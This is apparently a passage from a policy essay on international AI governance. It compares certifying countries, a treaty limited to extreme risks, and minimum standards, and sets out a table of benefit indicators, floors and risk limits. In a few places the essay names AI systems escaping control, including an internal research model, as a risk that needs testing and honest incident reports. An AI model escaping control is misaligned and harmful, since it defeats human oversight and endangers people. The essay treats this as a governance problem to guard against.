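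Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact is still only a proposal. Burnham told MPs that its four guardrails were meant to start a conversation and that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories to check them. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami later this month. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis, says the first task will be to agree on technical standards. It lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a tight timetable. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation, though Brown had the advantage of acting after a crisis, the crash of 2008.

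The starting point for global AI rules is also unfavourable. In September, G20 ministers agreed in the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) that members should develop their own policies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The same month, Burnham used his first speech to the UN to push for global AI rules. Trump rejects such rules, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026), although the UK and the US are building an AI defence partnership.

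Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Waiting makes some sense, because going first could put British companies at a disadvantage. But if every country waits for the others, none will legislate. An international standard also needs national regulators to enforce it. A British law would let other governments see how its rules work in practice.

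### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work like this:

1. Member countries agree on minimum rules for frontier AI outside the military.
2. Each country puts the rules into its own law and has a regulator that supervises its companies.
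3. The organisation audits whether the law meets the standard and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. Members ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and can also stop selling those countries AI chips.
5. After a transition period, a country that doesn't apply these trade measures can lose its own certificate.

Governments often prefer to leave sanctions to others. The final rule discourages this by putting a government's own exports at risk if it does nothing.

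Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. China accepts a foreign flight crew's licences only if they meet ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their goals.

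Another advantage of the design is that national regulators deal with the companies, so the United States would not have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, where they might learn commercial secrets. A country too poor to run its own regulator could also ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

Suppose a country exports $30 billion of AI products a year, and following the rules would cost its companies $5 billion. Joining pays once members buy more than a sixth of those exports. The first few members would therefore put little pressure on outsiders, but the pressure would grow with each country that joined.

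Enforcement is harder for AI than for aviation. An official can turn back an aircraft, but can't stop a consultant's report that an uncertified model helped to write. Members would also probably hurt themselves more than the United States by shutting out American AI, because so much of the world's software uses it.

No such organisation exists yet, although governments have begun to use trade measures on AI for other reasons. For example, the American order suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. That group has the trade power Trager and colleagues had in mind, but it targets China rather than unsafe AI.

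### A treaty on extreme risks only

In July 2026, a think tank called the Strategic Foresight Group proposed a narrower treaty that would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the treaty would apply to models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train and had abilities well beyond earlier ones. Developers would test these models for the four dangers before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

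The best argument for it is that governments are already doing parts of it. South Korean rules and a Chinese framework use thresholds near 10²⁶, and New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. In June, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would agree on a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

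This agreement is weaker than it sounds. The American scheme is voluntary, and the order rejects compulsory licensing. Some of the other examples are frameworks from a single company or laboratory, which don't bind governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the US and China moving further apart. Still, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. A narrow agreement is therefore more plausible than a broad one.

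The threshold would need regular revision. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Models with that ability would then fall far below the threshold.

A duty to report accidents could be the most useful part of an international agreement on AI. In 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors picked up the fallout two days later. Within five months, countries had written a treaty that required early warning of nuclear accidents that affect other countries. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory would leave no fallout for other countries to detect, so they would depend even more on an honest report.

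The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* has a more ambitious version with four tiers. Countries would regulate low-risk AI as they liked and license riskier systems under common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build those that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. This follows the allocation test closely, since control becomes more international as more people are exposed. But the joint laboratory would require the United States and China to share their most valuable technology, and neither seems close to agreeing.

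### Minimum rules with local discretion

Under this design, every member meets a common minimum and can add stricter rules. Many countries use ICAO standards this way, and Trahan's floor preemption would set the same kind of minimum for American states. Burnham's guardrails could become an international minimum if somebody turned them into measurable requirements.

A minimum standard can stop the cities or countries that adopt it from undercutting each other on safety, because none of them loses business to another by requiring tests that they all require.

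However, a minimum safety standard that every country accepts may be very weak. Suppose five countries would tolerate a 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 3% chance of catastrophe per decade. If all of them must agree, the limit will be 3%. A majority vote would set it at 0.5%, but the two most tolerant countries might then leave the agreement.

Letting a country set stricter rules than the minimum also doesn't protect it from risks that cross borders. The country that wants 0.1% can hold its own companies to that figure and still be exposed to its neighbour's 3%. Minimum rules therefore suit local harms, where people in different places can reasonably want different things.

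| | Certifying countries | Extreme-risk treaty | Minimum rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members agree on | Frontier rules and a regulator able to enforce them | Tests and incident reports for four dangers | A basic standard for many uses |
| Who inspects companies | National regulators, which the international body audits | Mostly national testers | National or local regulators |
| Penalty | Loss of trade | None stated | Whatever each place's law provides |
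| Works best for | Companies that sell abroad | Catastrophes that every government fears | Local harms |
| Main weakness | Too costly to use against the United States | Countries can hide incidents | Members may agree only on a low standard |

The three designs fit together fairly well. An extreme-risk treaty could set the limit, certification could provide a penalty for exceeding it, and minimum rules could cover everything else.

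### A one-page objective

The table combines these choices with the indicators and limits from earlier sections. Its numbers are examples, and elected governments would have to choose the real ones.

| Level responsible | City | Country | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit indicators** | Pupils' learning, waiting times and residents' satisfaction, from trials of each AI tool | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction and loneliness | Internet access, AI skills and use of proven AI tools in the poorest countries |
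| **Floor for the worst off** | No district gets a worse service than before, and anyone can reach a human | The income of the poorest fifth, after taxes and benefits, doesn't fall two years running | Clinics and schools in low-income countries have a backup model in case a foreign government cuts off their usual one |
| **Risk limit** | No group suffers more wrongful refusals than it did with human staff | Each of the two main developer countries gets half of the international limit | At most a 0.1% chance per decade, from all developers together, of an AI incident that kills more than 1 million people |
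| **Who verifies** | A national test laboratory and an outside auditor | An independent statistics office for benefits, and a safety institute with access to developers for risks | Scientists from several countries, most of them from outside the developer's |
| **What follows a breach** | The city suspends the tool and stops paying for it | The regulator halts the training or release, or ministers bring parliament a plan to restore incomes | Members close their markets to the developer and stop selling it chips |

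The rows have an order of priority. A government first discards policies that break the risk limit, then those that break the floor, and picks the most beneficial of the rest. Suppose one policy would bring gains of $50 billion but break the limit, another would bring $40 billion but make the poorest fifth poorer, and a third would bring $30 billion and pass both tests. The government should choose the third, unless it can use some of the $40 billion to fully compensate the poorest fifth, in which case the second policy would also pass and would be better.

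Each government would also have to state in advance whose gains it counts and how much extra weight it gives to poorer people. G20 ministers have made a start on the international indicators, but without setting any figures. They promised to promote AI skills for "all our peoples" and recognised the value of investment in connectivity, data and computing.

The international limit works out at about one in 10,000 a year. That is still ten times looser than the British nuclear target for each site, even though it covers an event that would kill at least 10,000 times as many people. Nobody can yet show whether the world meets the limit, so for now inspectors would have to rely on capability thresholds and tests of safeguards. A country that couldn't produce an upper estimate of its risk would count as over the limit.

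### Testing the objective

The city's rules still work well if companies relocate, because residents stay. A supplier that moves from London to Dubai must still meet the terms of its contract with London. A frontier developer also needs customers. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year, 60% of it from member countries, and the rules cost it $5 billion. Moving to a non-member country would save $5 billion but put $24 billion at risk.

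That threat fails if the developer doesn't plan to sell the model. A system that a company uses only for its own research could escape or help build something more dangerous without reaching a customer. Members would then have to rely on controlling chips, but the developer could move the chips it already owns. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns specialised AI hardware, with a unique number for each piece, so that regulators could at least see where large amounts of computing power are.

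Weak local capacity is easier to deal with. At a summit in Geneva in 2026, Berlin's representative acknowledged that cities differ in their ability to use AI well. Global Cities Hub's *Cities at the Centre of AI Governance at ‘AI for Good’* (2026) argues that international standards can narrow the gap. A town with one IT officer can choose from tools that a national laboratory has approved, then report any errors. The Hub is also looking at whether cities should adopt open models such as Apertus. These would give cities more control over residents' data, but someone would have to run the models. Countries without expert testers could borrow them from the AI Security Institute, whose help Burnham has offered to other governments.

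The drawback of shared testing is that if 500 towns rely on one laboratory and it misses a serious fault in a tool, all 500 have the fault. Towns therefore need a quick way to warn each other and the right to suspend an approved tool without waiting for the laboratory to agree.

A national override would weaken state safety laws more than it would limit what cities can contribute to the objective. The FRONTIER Act would leave state purchasing alone, and a city that declines to buy a tool isn't regulating anyone. To protect state safety laws, Congress could let an override begin only when an equally protective federal rule takes effect. But it can be hard to judge which rule is more protective. If a state requires reports of injuries within 24 hours, and a federal rule allows 72 hours but also covers near misses, neither is clearly stricter. A company can obey both, so the simplest answer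 is to keep both and override the state law only where obeying it would mean breaking the federal one.

The most serious problem is a major power refusing to accept the risk limit. In September, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that this set him apart even from Xi. Suppose one developer country keeps its risk to 0.05%, its share of the limit, while the other refuses and runs a 1% risk. The total risk is then about 1.05%, more than ten times the limit. Cities and countries could still pursue the benefits of AI and protect their poorest people, but the world would not have a working risk limit.

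Other governments would have some leverage. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Using either against the United States would invite retaliation and probably make cooperation on safety harder.

Offering the reluctant country weaker terms may be better. If it accepted testing and incident reports that cut its risk from 1% to 0.7%, the world's risk would fall by 0.3 percentage points, six times as much as if the other country halved its own risk from 0.1% to 0.05%.
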